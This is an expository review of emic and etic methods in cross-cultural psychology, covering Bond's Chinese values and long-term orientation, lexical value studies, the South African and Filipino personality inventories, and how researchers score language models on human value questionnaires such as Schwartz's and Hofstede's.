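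The two men were pleased with the agreement, but Hofstede (2019) recalls that they also wondered how much of it came from the researchers' similar Western minds. Bond decided to find out by starting from Chinese values instead.

### Forty Chinese values in 22 countries

Bond asked several Chinese scholars to list the values they considered most basic for Chinese people. His team turned the lists into a survey of 40 items, among them filial piety, thrift, having few desires and protecting one's face. University students, usually 50 men and 50 women per country, rated how important each item was to them. The team published results for 22 countries in 1987 under a collective name, the Chinese Culture Connection. Later accounts give 23 countries because Bond afterwards added a score for mainland China.

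The survey's items were emic in origin, though they came from scholars rather than ordinary people. For a student in Nigeria or Sweden, however, the survey was as much an imposed etic as the IBM questionnaire had been for an employee in Hong Kong.

The team corrected for respondents' habit of rating everything high or low, averaged each item by country, and ran a factor analysis on the averages. This ecological analysis, in which the cases are countries rather than people, produced four factors.

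| Factor | Typical values | Closest Hofstede dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Tolerance of others, harmony with others, solidarity | Individualism |
| Moral discipline | Moderation, having few desires | Power distance |
| Human-heartedness | Kindness, patience, courtesy | Masculinity |
| Confucian work dynamism | Perseverance, thrift | None |

The comparison with Hofstede's scores covers 20 countries. Three of the factors correlated with his dimensions at around .6, so each shares only about a third of its variation with the matching dimension. This overlap is notable because one list came from Chinese scholars and the other from an American company, but it doesn't prove that the paired dimensions are the same.

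The integration factor shows that country-level factors can look odd from inside a culture. Harmony with others is at its positive end, and filial piety, patriotism and chastity in women are at its negative end. Individualist countries gave relatively more weight to harmony, and collectivist ones to filial piety. Among Chinese students, however, the harmony scale of the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory helps to predict filial piety. Both results can be true, because values that are positively correlated across individuals may be negatively correlated across countries. The integration factor therefore cannot be taken to describe how Chinese people group their own values.

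Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance had no counterpart in the Chinese data, and Confucian work dynamism had none in the IBM data. Hofstede's explanation is that each survey lacked the questions that would have revealed the missing dimension. He calls the effect of the researchers' own culture the study's most important conclusion.

### How Confucian work dynamism became long-term orientation

Eight values define the factor that Hofstede's questionnaire had missed. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*, reprint their loadings.

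| Positive pole | Loading | Negative pole | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance | .76 | Personal steadiness and stability | −.76 |
| Ordering relationships by status | .64 | Protecting one's face | −.72 |
| Thrift | .63 | Respect for tradition | −.62 |
| Having a sense of shame | .61 | Returning greetings, favours and gifts | −.58 |

Bond chose the name "Confucian work dynamism" because most of the eight values it covers appear in the teachings of Confucius, and because he saw the positive ones as dynamic and the negative ones as static. The word "work" was an interpretation, since none of the eight values refers specifically to work.

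Confucian work dynamism, a dimension of the Chinese Value Survey, has thrift at one end and face and the return of favours at the other. In the first factor analysis of the Chinese personality inventory, all three loaded in the same direction. East Asian countries scored high on Confucian work dynamism, so their students gave the "Chinese" values of face and returning favours less weight, relative to the rest of the list, than students elsewhere did.

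The factor became famous because it correlated .70 with national economic growth from 1965 to 1984. Franke, Hofstede and Bond (1991) report in *Cultural roots of economic performance* that cultural values, measured with the Western and Chinese surveys together, explain more than half the differences in growth among 18 countries in one period and 20 in another. Nobody had picked the Chinese values to predict growth, which makes the result more impressive. But several East Asian economies boomed in those decades, and in such a small sample they could produce much of the correlation by themselves.

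Hofstede added the factor to his model in 1991 and renamed it long-term versus short-term orientation. The new name made it usable in places where people had not read Confucius, and it suits thrift and perseverance well enough, but it fits the other six values less well. A reader would not guess that a country's long-term orientation score partly reflects respect for rank and a sense of shame. Returning favours becomes a sign of short-term thinking, although people who keep track of favours for years could reasonably call it an investment in the future. The name also hides that both poles consist of Confucian values. Bond had contrasted two kinds of Confucian teaching, and the new name turned this into a contrast between planning ahead and living for the present.

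### Fang's critique and the replies

The management scholar Tony Fang criticized the dimension in 2003, drawing on Chinese philosophy and the Chinese wording of the items. He argued that many of the 40 values are redundant because their Chinese terms overlap in meaning. He also argued that a dimension with a good end and a bad end goes against the principle of yin and yang, in which opposites complete each other. Most Chinese readers would not see perseverance and steadiness, or shame and face, as opposites, yet the dimension places them at opposite ends.

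Minkov and Hofstede answered that Fang had only compared meanings and had no data on whether the values correlate among Chinese people. Even if the values do correlate, they added, it would not matter, because the survey compares nations and only correlations across nations count. This is a good defence of the dimension as a way to compare countries, but in making it they concede much of what Fang cared about. If it makes no difference how Chinese people connect these values, the dimension is not emic, even though its items may be.

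The reply also leaves some of the redundancy problem unsolved, because near-synonyms in a list can produce a factor by themselves in country-level analyses as well as individual-level ones.

Fang's reading can be partly tested on individuals. Montag, Ko and Sindermann (2022) gave the survey to 813 people in German, 404 in English and 331 in Taiwan. Their final version has 29 items and two factors, one of which they named Chinese traditionalism. It fitted better than the other models they tried, though still not well. The four original factors may describe differences between countries, but they are a poor guide to how individuals differ. Hofstede's dimensions pose the same problem for anyone who wants to score a single person or language model.

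Minkov and Hofstede answered the critics mainly with a replication. They searched the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey with Western origins, for questions that resembled the eight values, and found ten with data from 38 countries. Some were close matches, such as whether thrift is an important quality for children to learn. Others were loose, with national pride standing in for face and religious faith for personal stability. They had predicted one factor but found two. The larger explained 51% of the variation, with thrift and perseverance at one end and service to others, national pride and religious faith at the other. The smaller was about close families and resembled collectivism.

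Scores on the larger factor correlated .81 with the Chinese survey's scores, ignoring a reversed sign. The correlation covers only 13 countries, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about .47 to .94. The new scores, mostly from data collected in 1998 and 1999, also correlated .46 with income growth over the following decade, or .58 after controlling for how rich each country was at the start. The link with growth therefore also appeared outside the boom years in which it was first found, although it was weaker.

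The authors conclude that the dimension is universal, and neither a Chinese nor a Western artefact. They chose questions that resembled the Chinese items, so the replication can't show that a researcher starting from the Western survey would have found the factor. Nobody did for about two decades, though the survey included questions on thrift and perseverance. That delay is probably the best evidence that the Chinese list added something, because later researchers used it to choose which questions to analyse.

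Further evidence comes from a survey that Niels Noorderhaven and Bassirou Tidjani published in 2001. They made it in the same way as Bond's, with items suggested by Africans, and students in 14 countries answered it. It yielded a mirror image of the dimension, with African countries at the short-term end and East Asian ones at the long-term end.

It is less clear what the dimension measures. Minkov and Hofstede call naming dimensions more an art than a science, and say no interpretation yet fully explains why thrift and perseverance are opposed to stability, tradition and helping others. They also found high scores in Eastern Europe, which makes "Confucian" a doubtful label. Bond himself later gave up on the original version. In *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (2018), Minkov, Bond and colleagues write that long-term orientation lacks theoretical coherence. Using data from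 nearly 53,000 respondents in 54 countries, they replaced it with flexibility versus monumentalism, which contrasts humble, adaptable people with those whose sense of self is proud and fixed, like a monument. The new dimension predicts educational achievement better than the old one did. It is based on questions about self-regard, consistency and willingness to help, so the definition no longer includes thrift, which had seemed the most clearly Chinese and long-term value.

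*A classification of Chinese culture* (Fan, 2000) started from the 40 values supplied by Bond's scholars and arrived at 71 core values. A list that depends on what a few informants think of can always be corrected in this way.

### Value words in the dictionary

Using a dictionary seems to avoid the problem of incomplete lists, since its compilers tried to include everything. The lexical approach assumes that people coin words for whatever matters in daily life, so searching the whole vocabulary should turn up all the important categories. Personality psychologists arrived at the Big Five largely this way.

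To find values in a dictionary, researchers mark every word that could name something people live by. They remove synonyms, rare words and words that raters do not recognise as values. A sample of speakers then rates how far each remaining word is a guiding principle in their lives, and the researchers run a factor analysis or, very often, the closely related principal-component analysis on the ratings.

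Toivo Aavik and Jüri Allik were the first to do this for values, in Estonian, in 2002. They found 560 value words, cut them to 78, and had 294 people rate them. The ratings produced six factors, which they called benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realisation.

Aavik and Allik compared people's scores on the Estonian value factors with their scores on Schwartz's ten types, which are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. The correlations were only moderate, and each Estonian factor was related to several of Schwartz's types. The match looks closer from the names alone, because benevolence and hedonism appear in both lists, self-enhancement would cover power and achievement, and conservatism would cover tradition, conformity and security. The two sets were more alike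 in their overall structure. Schwartz arranges his types along two broad contrasts, self-interest against concern for others and openness to change against conservation, and the Estonian values had the same general arrangement.

All six Estonian factors were also positively related and loaded on one overall dimension. This may be because some people care more about values of every kind, but a habit of giving high ratings to everything would produce the same pattern. Bond's team had corrected for that habit before its analysis.

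Other lexical studies have produced different lists of values. Walter Renner's 2003 study of German in Austria found five factors: intellectualism, harmony, religiosity, materialism and conservatism. Schwartz has no separate type for religion and counts devoutness under tradition. Researchers who applied the method to a military organisation also found five factors: freedom, social cohesion, good soldiership, mutual respect and military conformity. Soldiers plainly distinguish good soldiership, a category that would not come up in a general survey.

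The difference between Estonia and Austria may come from the studies' methods rather than from differences between Estonians and Austrians. Daouk-Öyry, Van de Vijver and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating global and local perspectives in psycholexical studies*, warn that one team may keep nouns where another keeps adjectives, or stop at five factors where another would have accepted six. They were writing about personality, but the warning applies just as well to values. They recommend combining a standard procedure, which allows comparison, with a local one that follows the particular language.

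Locally written items don't always lead to new categories. Turkish researchers gave 593 students in Istanbul ten items for Schwartz's values together with 23 locally written items about goals in work and achievement. The two sets combined into a circular arrangement much like the one Schwartz proposes, in which neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones conflict. His theory already covers work and achievement, so this was a fairly easy test of it.

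### What single words leave out

Several of the items in Bond's survey could not have come from a search for single words in an English dictionary. English has no one word for ordering relationships by status and observing that order, or for returning greetings, favours and gifts. Chinese has *ren qing* for much of the second idea, so a lexical study in Chinese might find it. The results therefore depend on which ideas a language expresses in a single word. People can hold a value firmly but always express it in a proverb or a rule, such as the saying that all things prosper when a family lives in harmony.

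A single word also leaves out who owes what to whom. If two people both give "loyalty" the highest rating, but one means loyalty to a brother and the other loyalty to an employer, the factor analysis will treat them as agreeing. Ratings of separate words are weak evidence of which value a person would put first when two conflict, and most value words get fairly high ratings because nearly all of them sound good.

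Dictionaries also don't record how often speakers use a word. They list archaic virtues beside current ones, and researchers decide which to drop. Aavik and Allik removed 482 of their 560 words before most of their participants saw the list, so turning the vocabulary into a questionnaire took a great deal of judgment. Teams that apply the lexical method to words generated by language models have to make similar cuts.

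## South African and Filipino inventories: when local categories add something and when they do not

Psychologists who wanted one personality test for all of South Africa started from interviews because some of the country's 11 official languages had no easily accessible dictionary from which to collect trait or value words. Psychologists in the Philippines used a dictionary, interviews and two locally written inventories, and compared the results with the Big Five.

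The South African team concluded that the Big Five needed to cover more about relations between people, while the researchers in the Philippines concluded that it already covered most of what the local inventories measured. They disagree partly because their findings differed and partly because they set different thresholds for how much overlap makes a local scale redundant.

### Interviews in 11 languages

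South African psychologists had mostly relied on Western tests, which many people saw as tools for maintaining ethnic inequality. Employment law there now allows a psychological test only if it has proved reliable, valid, fair and free of bias across groups. Few of the tests in use had much evidence that they met this standard.

*Similarities and Differences in Implicit Personality Concepts across Ethnocultural Groups* (Valchev, Nel and colleagues, 2012) draws on 1,190 of the project's interviews, including 1,027 with Black South Africans, or about 114 for each of the nine Bantu languages. Interviewers asked people in their own language to describe themselves and nine others they knew well, such as a parent and their best friend of each sex.

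The interviews produced over 50,000 utterances, which the team translated into English and grouped by meaning and by which descriptions tended to occur together. The team reduced these to about 550 subfacets, then 188 facets, 37 subclusters and finally nine clusters. For example, "organized" and "tidy" are facets of orderliness, which belongs to the conscientiousness cluster. The other clusters are emotional stability, extraversion, openness, intellect, integrity, relationship harmony, soft-heartedness and facilitating, which means being a good guide in life and a good influence on others. Western models have little that resembles facilitating.

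To check the grouping, the researchers had students rate how similar the 37 subclusters were. The ratings largely supported the nine clusters, but several concepts about social relations did not fall in the clusters the researchers had assigned them to. The grouping is therefore weaker in the same area where the South African list is richer than the Big Five.

All nine clusters appeared in every ethnic group that Valchev and colleagues compared. Of the 188 facets, 150 occurred in at least seven languages and only ten in one or two. This is good evidence that the categories are widely shared, although translation into English may have exaggerated the overlap. If two Zulu words are both translated as "kind", the distinction between them is lost before the sorting starts.

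The groups differed more in what they emphasised. Black participants talked more about relations with others and about social norms, White participants talked more about personal growth, and Indian participants were in between. Black participants also described people more through behaviour and preferences than through traits. For example, they were more likely to mention that someone takes care of friends when they are ill, while White participants more often used a word like "outgoing". A list of trait adjectives would therefore have suited the White minority best, even if it had drawn on excellent dictionaries for all 11 languages.

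### What the team removed

The team wrote 2,574 English items from the 188 facets, often reusing what people had said in the interviews. Each item was short, in the first person and about concrete behaviour. After testing the items on students, the team kept 571, which professionals then translated into the other ten languages.

The translators' comments led to the heaviest cuts. The team removed 181 items because their idiomatic wording might be hard to understand, 100 because they were longer than ten words in at least one language, and 40 because they used abstract trait terms. This left 250 items. These rules make sense for a test that must work in 11 languages, but idioms that are hard to translate are also likely to express distinctions that only some speakers make. Like Berry's filter for derived etics, the rules can discard those distinctions.

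In *The South African Personality Inventory (SAPI)*, Fetvadjiev, Meiring and colleagues (2015) gave the 250 items to 1,364 people, about two thirds of them students, and cut the list to 146 items in 18 scales. Everyone answered in English, so the results do not yet show that the other ten language versions work.

The team judged that six factors fitted the 18 scales best. Four resembled neuroticism, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and two social-relational factors took the place of agreeableness. The positive one included warm-heartedness (.88), interpersonal relatedness (.83), facilitating (.78) and social intelligence (.55). The negative one included hostility and egoism (.92), conflict-seeking (.75) and deceitfulness (.65). The interpersonal relatedness scale has nine items on matters like helping people live in peace, and is much narrower than the Chinese factor of the same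 name. The positive and negative factors correlated −.45, so people who are seldom hostile are not necessarily the ones who help and guide others.

The six factors were similar across Black, Coloured (the South African term for people of mixed descent), Indian and White participants. Of 24 congruence coefficients, 19 reached .95, and the lowest was .85. The team had added and removed items to make the factors match across groups, so some of this agreement comes from how they selected items. But the structure held up fairly well in a new sample of 139 Black and 270 White students.

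### How many social-relational factors survive

To see whether the social-relational factors were new, Fetvadjiev and colleagues gave 220 White students both the South African inventory and the Basic Traits Inventory, a Big Five questionnaire written in South Africa. They analysed the scales of both together and preferred a seven-factor solution, with the Big Five and two social-relational factors. In the six-factor and five-factor solutions, the two social-relational factors merged into one with a positive and a negative end, and with five factors openness also disappeared. At least one social-relational factor therefore appeared in all three solutions, but whether there are two depends on how many factors the analyst keeps.

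The South African scales for curiosity (.53), intellect (.47) and emotional balance (.43) also loaded on the positive factor, though none of them is about relationships. No scale from the Big Five questionnaire loaded above .27 on it. Fetvadjiev and colleagues suspect that curiosity and intellect loaded on it because respondents wanted to look good. The questionnaires' format is another possible cause. One questionnaire presents its items in blocks, trait by trait, and the other mixes them, so answers may correlate partly because they come from the same form. This would also help to explain why the factor correlated only .13 with agreeableness, though both are largely about kindness.

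The team then used the Big Five to predict scores on the South African factors. The table gives the multiple correlation, *R*, between predicted and actual scores, and its square.

| Factor | *R* | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Positive social-relational | .64 | 41% |
| Negative social-relational | .51 | 26% |

Earlier researchers on local inventories, including those in the Philippines, had treated an *R* above .40 as a sign of high overlap. Both factors exceed that threshold, but Fetvadjiev and colleagues object that agreeableness does too, because the other four Big Five traits predicted it with an *R* of .53. They propose calling a factor redundant only if the Big Five explain at least 75% of its variance, an *R* of about .87.

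Their objection to the old limit is convincing, but the new one is so lenient that few scales of any kind would count as redundant. It comes from a rule of thumb in meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies. The choice of limit also matters for other inventories. Under the .40 rule, the Chinese ren qing scale counts as distinct in all three samples tested against the Big Five, while the harmony scale does so in only two.

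The joint analysis is also limited because it covered only White students. The researchers repeated it with 102 Black students and found a similar structure, but the multiple correlations were on average .10 higher. If that holds in a larger sample, the local scales are least distinct from the Big Five in the group that supplied most of the descriptions used to build them.

The project has also strengthened the case for the Big Five. The South African team started from what people said about their friends and relatives, not from a questionnaire designed to measure five factors, and still found something close to four of the five. Fetvadjiev and colleagues suggest that if more local studies reach the same result, psychologists could regard the Big Five as a derived etic rather than an imposed one.

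Of the 18 South African scales, the Big Five explained traditionalism and religiosity least (*R* = .38). This scale includes items such as believing in tradition. In an eight-factor solution, it formed a factor with the Big Five questionnaire's scale for openness to different values. The team discarded this factor because it had only two scales, but noted that it may reflect an overlap between personality and values. It is probably the most interesting leftover in the data for anyone compiling a list of values.

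### Filipino scales and the five-factor model

Researchers in the Philippines had several local lists to test. Carlota's 1987 inventory has 19 traits, most of them drawn from interviews with nearly 300 people aged 13 to 80, who described themselves, someone they liked and someone they disliked. Enriquez and Guanzon's 1985 inventory has 24 traits, drawn from interviews, word associations, proverbs, dictionaries and the research literature. Timothy Church and his colleagues added a lexical instrument. They began with 6,900 words for describing people in a Filipino dictionary and cut them to 1,297 adjectives about personality.

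Katigbak, Church and colleagues (2002), in *Are indigenous personality dimensions culture specific?*, gave 508 Filipino students three Philippine personality inventories and the Filipino version of the long NEO questionnaire. They concluded that the five-factor model covers most of the local dimensions well. They thought the few it covers less well are also known in the West, but may matter more in the Philippines or combine traits somewhat differently.

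Del Pilar (2017), in *The Development of the Masaklaw na Panukat ng Loob (Mapa ng Loob)*, goes through the evidence inventory by inventory. He was one of the team. Carlota's 19 scales gave four factors:

- Sociability, cheerfulness and social curiosity formed a factor that correlated .71 with NEO extraversion.
- Orderliness, responsibleness, achievement, thoughtfulness and honesty formed one that correlated .57 with conscientiousness.
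- Creativity, intelligence and risk-taking, with obedience at the opposite end, correlated .45 with openness.
- Respectfulness, helpfulness, understanding, humility, patience and emotional stability all went together, and this factor correlated .53 with agreeableness and −.57 with neuroticism.

The Filipino inventory thus covers familiar traits, but respondents' answers group them differently. Katigbak and colleagues thought that agreeableness and neuroticism had merged because the inventory has only two scales related to neuroticism. That is plausible, since openness appeared or disappeared in the Chinese data depending on how many scales measured it.

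Enriquez and Guanzon's inventory matched four of the Big Five, with correlations of .53 to .60. It had no proper openness factor. Its factor for autonomy and will correlated most strongly with agreeableness, at only −.36.

The lexical instrument produced six meaningful factors. The next table shows how closely each matches the Big Five, as measured first by the short NEO questionnaire and then by Filipino adjectives that judges had sorted under the Big Five headings.

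| Filipino factor | Closest NEO trait | Closest trait, Filipino adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others (versus egotism) | Agreeableness .54 | Agreeableness .81 |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness .33 | Conscientiousness .77 |
| Gregariousness | Extraversion .44 | Extraversion .66 |
| Intellect | Openness .34 | Openness .56 |
| Self-assurance | Neuroticism −.33 | Neuroticism −.58 |
| Temperamentalness | Neuroticism .22 | Conscientiousness −.54 |

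The right-hand column exaggerates how well the Big Five fit, because its adjectives come from the same list of 248 as the Filipino factors, in the same format, which raises the correlations. The NEO column is a harder test, and its matches range from moderate to weak. Temperamentalness correlates only .22 with neuroticism there, so the two share about 5% of their variation. In the adjective ratings, temperamentalness was related to low conscientiousness, low agreeableness (−.45) and neuroticism (.40). Church's team could assign almost every Filipino adjective to a Big Five heading, but no single heading matches this factor.

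Del Pilar took the good overall fit as justification for building a new inventory, with 20 Filipino trait scales arranged under the Big Five. Its developers chose traits partly for how well they marked one of the five factors. They later replaced some, including broad-mindedness and emotional stability, mainly to get a clear five-factor structure, and rewrote humility, which they found too complex, as modesty. The finished inventory has a very clear five-factor structure, but this should not count as further evidence that Filipino personality has five factors, because the developers chose and replaced traits partly to fit that structure.

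A good fit also does not mean that scores can be compared across cultures. In *Studying Personality Traits Across Cultures*, Church and Katigbak (2002) report that about 40% of the items in the long NEO questionnaire worked differently for Filipino and American students, although most were still usable in both countries. They also asked 43 people who knew both cultures to predict which group would score higher on each of the 30 NEO facets. The predictions agreed well with the research literature on Filipino personality but only partly with the actual scores.

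### The demand for incremental validity

Church's practical test for a local inventory is whether adding it to imported ones improves prediction (incremental validity), and he accepts that the Chinese inventory passes. To test the Filipino inventories, Katigbak and colleagues chose eight things they thought relevant in Philippine society: smoking, drinking, gambling, praying, being accident-prone, and tolerance of homosexuality, premarital sex and extramarital sex. Students reported on all eight themselves. The best local scales and the best NEO scales predicted these reports about equally well. Adding the local scales to the imported ones improved the predictions by a modest but statistically significant amount.

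Yik and Bond (1993), in *Exploring the Dimensions of Chinese Person Perception with Indigenous and Imported Constructs*, had reached a similar result in Hong Kong. They found six factors with American adjective scales and six with scales by Chinese psychologists. The American factors explained all but one of the Chinese ones, and neither set better predicted the outcomes they chose. If other outcomes gave the same result, they wrote, it would be hard to justify the cost of local instruments on scientific grounds. This challenge is fair, since the South African team ran interviews in 11 languages and wrote more than 2,500 items to get an inventory that still has four familiar factors.

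One reply is that equal prediction says little about whether two scales measure the same thing. Suppose an imported scale and a local scale each correlate .30 with some outcome, so each alone explains 9% of the variation in it. What they explain together depends on the correlation between them, *r*₁₂:

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

| Correlation between the two scales | Explained by either alone | Explained by both |
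|---|---|---|
| .90 | 9% | 9.5% |
| .60 | 9% | 11% |
| 0 | 9% | 18% |

The two scales predict equally well in every row, but they range from nearly identical in the top row to having nothing in common in the bottom row. The Filipino result looks most like the middle row, because the scales predicted equally well and using both gave a modest gain.

The formula is also symmetrical. In the middle row, the local and imported scales each add about two percentage points to the other. The local scale has to be justified only because it is entered second, and that order reflects which inventory psychologists already had. Researchers have decent reasons to put the Big Five first, chiefly the amount of research that uses them, but those reasons have more to do with their own convenience than with how people in the Philippines or Hong Kong see one another.

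Another reply is that none of the eight Filipino outcomes is about how people treat their relatives, friends or neighbours, which is where local scales in China and South Africa differ most from the Big Five. Tests on gambling and accidents can't show that a scale for respectfulness is unnecessary. The choice of outcomes can also favour local scales, as with the Chinese harmony scale and filial piety. It would be fairer to let members of the culture say which outcomes matter before anyone writes the scales. Researchers also seldom test local inventories outside their home culture. Fetvadjiev, Neha and colleagues, who used the South African inventory in New Zealand, complain in *The Cross-Cultural Relevance of Indigenous Measures* that such work has mostly compared East with West and paid little attention to prediction.

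Yik and Bond found that the American factors explained the Chinese ones only in complicated combinations. They suggest that imported measures may divide up the world differently and still predict behaviour as well. Church and Katigbak likewise found that Filipino and Big Five dimensions overlap a great deal but divide personality differently. This difference doesn't matter to an employer who only wants to predict absences, as long as the scales predict them. But a profile meant to be recognisable to Filipinos loses something if temperamentalness appears only as a mixture of three other scores, because readers won't work out the mixture.

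Bond later put more weight on what imported tests miss. *Localizing the imperial outreach* (2000) argues that importing measures saves resources but cuts short the development of local theory, and that local Chinese measures reveal a dimension that supposedly comprehensive imported ones miss. His questionnaire evidence is the Chinese tradition factor in the Chinese inventory.

### Amae outside Japan

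A local category can also draw attention to something that other cultures have but do not name. The Japanese notion of amae involves making a request that would be out of place given one's age or role, while assuming that the other person will accept it. English has no word for this, so a lexical study in English would not find it, and one might assume that Americans don't experience it.

An experiment published in 2006 suggests that they do. American and Japanese participants read stories in which a friend made an inappropriate request of them, made no request, or took the request to another friend. Both groups felt more positive emotion and saw the friend as closer to them when the friend had asked them. The study measured only reactions to stories, but researchers would probably not have designed it without the Japanese word.

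The Americans also felt more in control when the friend asked them for the favour than when the friend did not, but the Japanese participants showed no such pattern. *A Multifaceted View of the Concept of Amae* (2004) argues that amae also varies within Japan, differing across several contexts and three phases of development. A questionnaire with a single amae score would not distinguish a toddler's clinging from an adult's presumptuous request for a favour.

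## Human value questionnaires given to language models

Most researchers who study the values of language models take a theory of human values, turn its questionnaire into prompts and score the replies. Few have started, as the South African team did, by collecting what their subjects say and then deriving categories from it. Using a human questionnaire in this way is an imposed etic, which is easy to overlook because a language model will answer almost any questionnaire, whether or not the questions suit it.

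### Schwartz's circle and Hofstede's dimensions

Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, and universalism. Benevolence means care for people close to oneself, and universalism means concern for everyone and for nature. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict, so people who rate power highly tend to rate universalism lower. The theory is mainly about priorities, since most people consider most of the values at least fairly important and differ in which ones they put first.

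Hofstede's model now has six dimensions. The newest is indulgence versus restraint, or how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves. The dimension once called masculinity is now "motivation towards achievement and success". A researcher who scores a single language model on these dimensions treats it as if it were a country.

### From a questionnaire item to a profile

The Portrait Values Questionnaire is a common measure of Schwartz's values. Each item describes what matters to a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. An invented example is "It is important to her to decide for herself how to live."

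Researchers wrap such an item in instructions before giving it to a model. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave personality tests to 18 models. Each prompt told the model to answer as a person with a short life story, such as someone who works in an animal shelter, then introduced the statement, presented it, and ended with the answer scale. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to each permitted answer and took the most likely one, rather than letting the model write freely. Each item had its own prompt, so earlier items could not affect later ones.

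Since small changes of wording can change the answer, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, asked every question in six ways, with three phrasings and both orders of the answer options, and averaged the results. They then averaged the ratings for each value and subtracted the model's average over all items, a step called centring. With invented ratings for only four values, whose overall average is 4.3, it works like this:

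| Value | Average rating | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.4 | +1.1 |
| Self-direction | 5.0 | +0.7 |
| Tradition | 3.8 | −0.5 |
| Power | 3.0 | −1.3 |

A model that rated everything half a point higher would have the same centred scores. Centring therefore removes a general tendency to give high or low ratings, which Bond's team removed from its students' ratings too. But it also removes any real difference in how strongly two models endorse values overall, so the profile shows only relative priorities.

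*Do LLMs Have Values?* reaches Schwartz's ten values by a longer route, from 242 questions in the World Values Survey. A model's score on value *d* is

$$v_d = \sum_{q} w_{qd} \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,\phi_d(a)$$

where *P*(*a* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q*, and *φ* turns that answer into a number. The weight *w* is +1 if agreeing with the question expresses the value, −1 if it expresses the opposite, and 0 if the question has nothing to do with it. The researchers put each question into 625 different background situations, which varied economic conditions, social norms, risk and hierarchy. That makes about 151,000 answers per model.

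The World Values Survey's questions were not written for Schwartz's theory. The ten scores therefore depend on someone's judgment of which question expresses which value, and collecting more answers cannot correct a wrong weight.

### Who is an insider?

Researchers who want an emic list of values for a language model must specify whose distinctions it should reflect. They could record the distinctions of a human culture whose members use the model and judge its replies, or they could treat the model itself as a respondent and collect its own terms.

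Users in Korea, for example, could explain which replies they find considerate and which they find cold. Their distinctions would be emic in the ordinary sense, but they would be describing something outside their culture. The same model also serves people in many other countries, and its training text came from a mixture of cultures that no single group of users represents.

Language models' default advice probably fits English-speaking cultures best. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, gave three models 9,261 everyday scenarios based on social norms in 75 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the documented norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than the norms of the other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Another model wrote the scenarios from short country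 profiles, so they are only a rough guide to how people in each country behave, but the gap is large.

Recruiting insiders also does not make a study emic if the researchers still choose the questions. For example, Korean users who rate replies on scales written outside Korea are still using outsiders' categories. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that cultural assumptions enter even evaluations that look neutral, and that researchers should examine their own position as well as the model's answers.

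A language model resembles a culture in that it uses words in regular ways that outside categories might not capture. Projects such as ValueLex therefore build value systems from models' output. But a model learned its words from people, and its developer then trained it to prefer some ways of talking about itself. It also has no community whose members could correct one another's account of what a word means.

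It is unclear what counts as one respondent. Serapio-García's team created 1,250 simulated respondents from each model by varying the life story and instructions it was given, so the team's statistics partly measure how consistently a model can play different people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* treats each model as a population with a spread of answers. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, count each model as one respondent but call the question open.

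### Models beside people

*Do LLMs Have Values?* compares 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents. The human answers formed a broad, connected cloud, which the paper divides into five types of people. The models' answers mostly formed tight clusters at the edge of the cloud or outside it. Twelve well-known closed models were on average 0.98 from the human mean, and ten open models averaged 0.75. The average distance between people was 0.53. Most models were further from their most similar country than any two countries were from each other.

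Nine of the twelve closed models most resembled the rarest type of person, who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about 10% of respondents. The researchers suggest that training amplifies the most positively framed human preferences. However, about 92% of the gap between models and people was a shift in average scores, which could also arise if models and people use answer scales differently. Only a test of equivalence could separate the two explanations.

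Han and colleagues scored 44 models on the same ten values, with different results. Their models generally prioritized benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition, power and achievement. In the larger study, security is not among the top three values of any of the 22 models listed individually, and achievement is in the top three for half of them. The two studies tested different sets of models with different questions, so both results may be accurate for their own data. But a reader who saw only the names of the ten values would assume the profiles were interchangeable.

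Models also seem to misjudge differences between groups of people, understating some and overstating others. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' scores for different countries bunched near the middle of nearly all six Hofstede dimensions, although the human scores differ widely. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o exaggerated the differences between men and women on conformity and tradition, and between the political left and right.

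### A Chinese model that did not match China

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) used statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", instead of a questionnaire. Two American and two Chinese models, working in English and in Chinese, labelled each statement with the Hofstede dimensions it was relevant to and scored what agreeing with it implied, from −2 to +2. That left 281 statements. Four people checked a sample of 56 and confirmed about 95% of the relevance judgments, though they often disagreed with one another about the scores.

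The same four models then answered whether they agreed with the statements. On all six dimensions, the American and Chinese pairs of models differed in the same direction as Hofstede's scores for the two countries. This comparison used only the statements on which the pairs disagreed, which guaranteed a gap but not its direction. The pattern is less clear in the scores for single models, which were averaged over all relevant statements, with each model prompted in the main language of its home country.

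| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Achievement and success | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

In Hofstede's data, China has high power distance, high achievement and low indulgence. DeepSeek's answers differed from China's scores on all three and looked more like Llama's. Qwen matched China only relative to the other models, although Negru and colleagues say it matched throughout. Its power distance score was about zero, close to GPT-4.1's.

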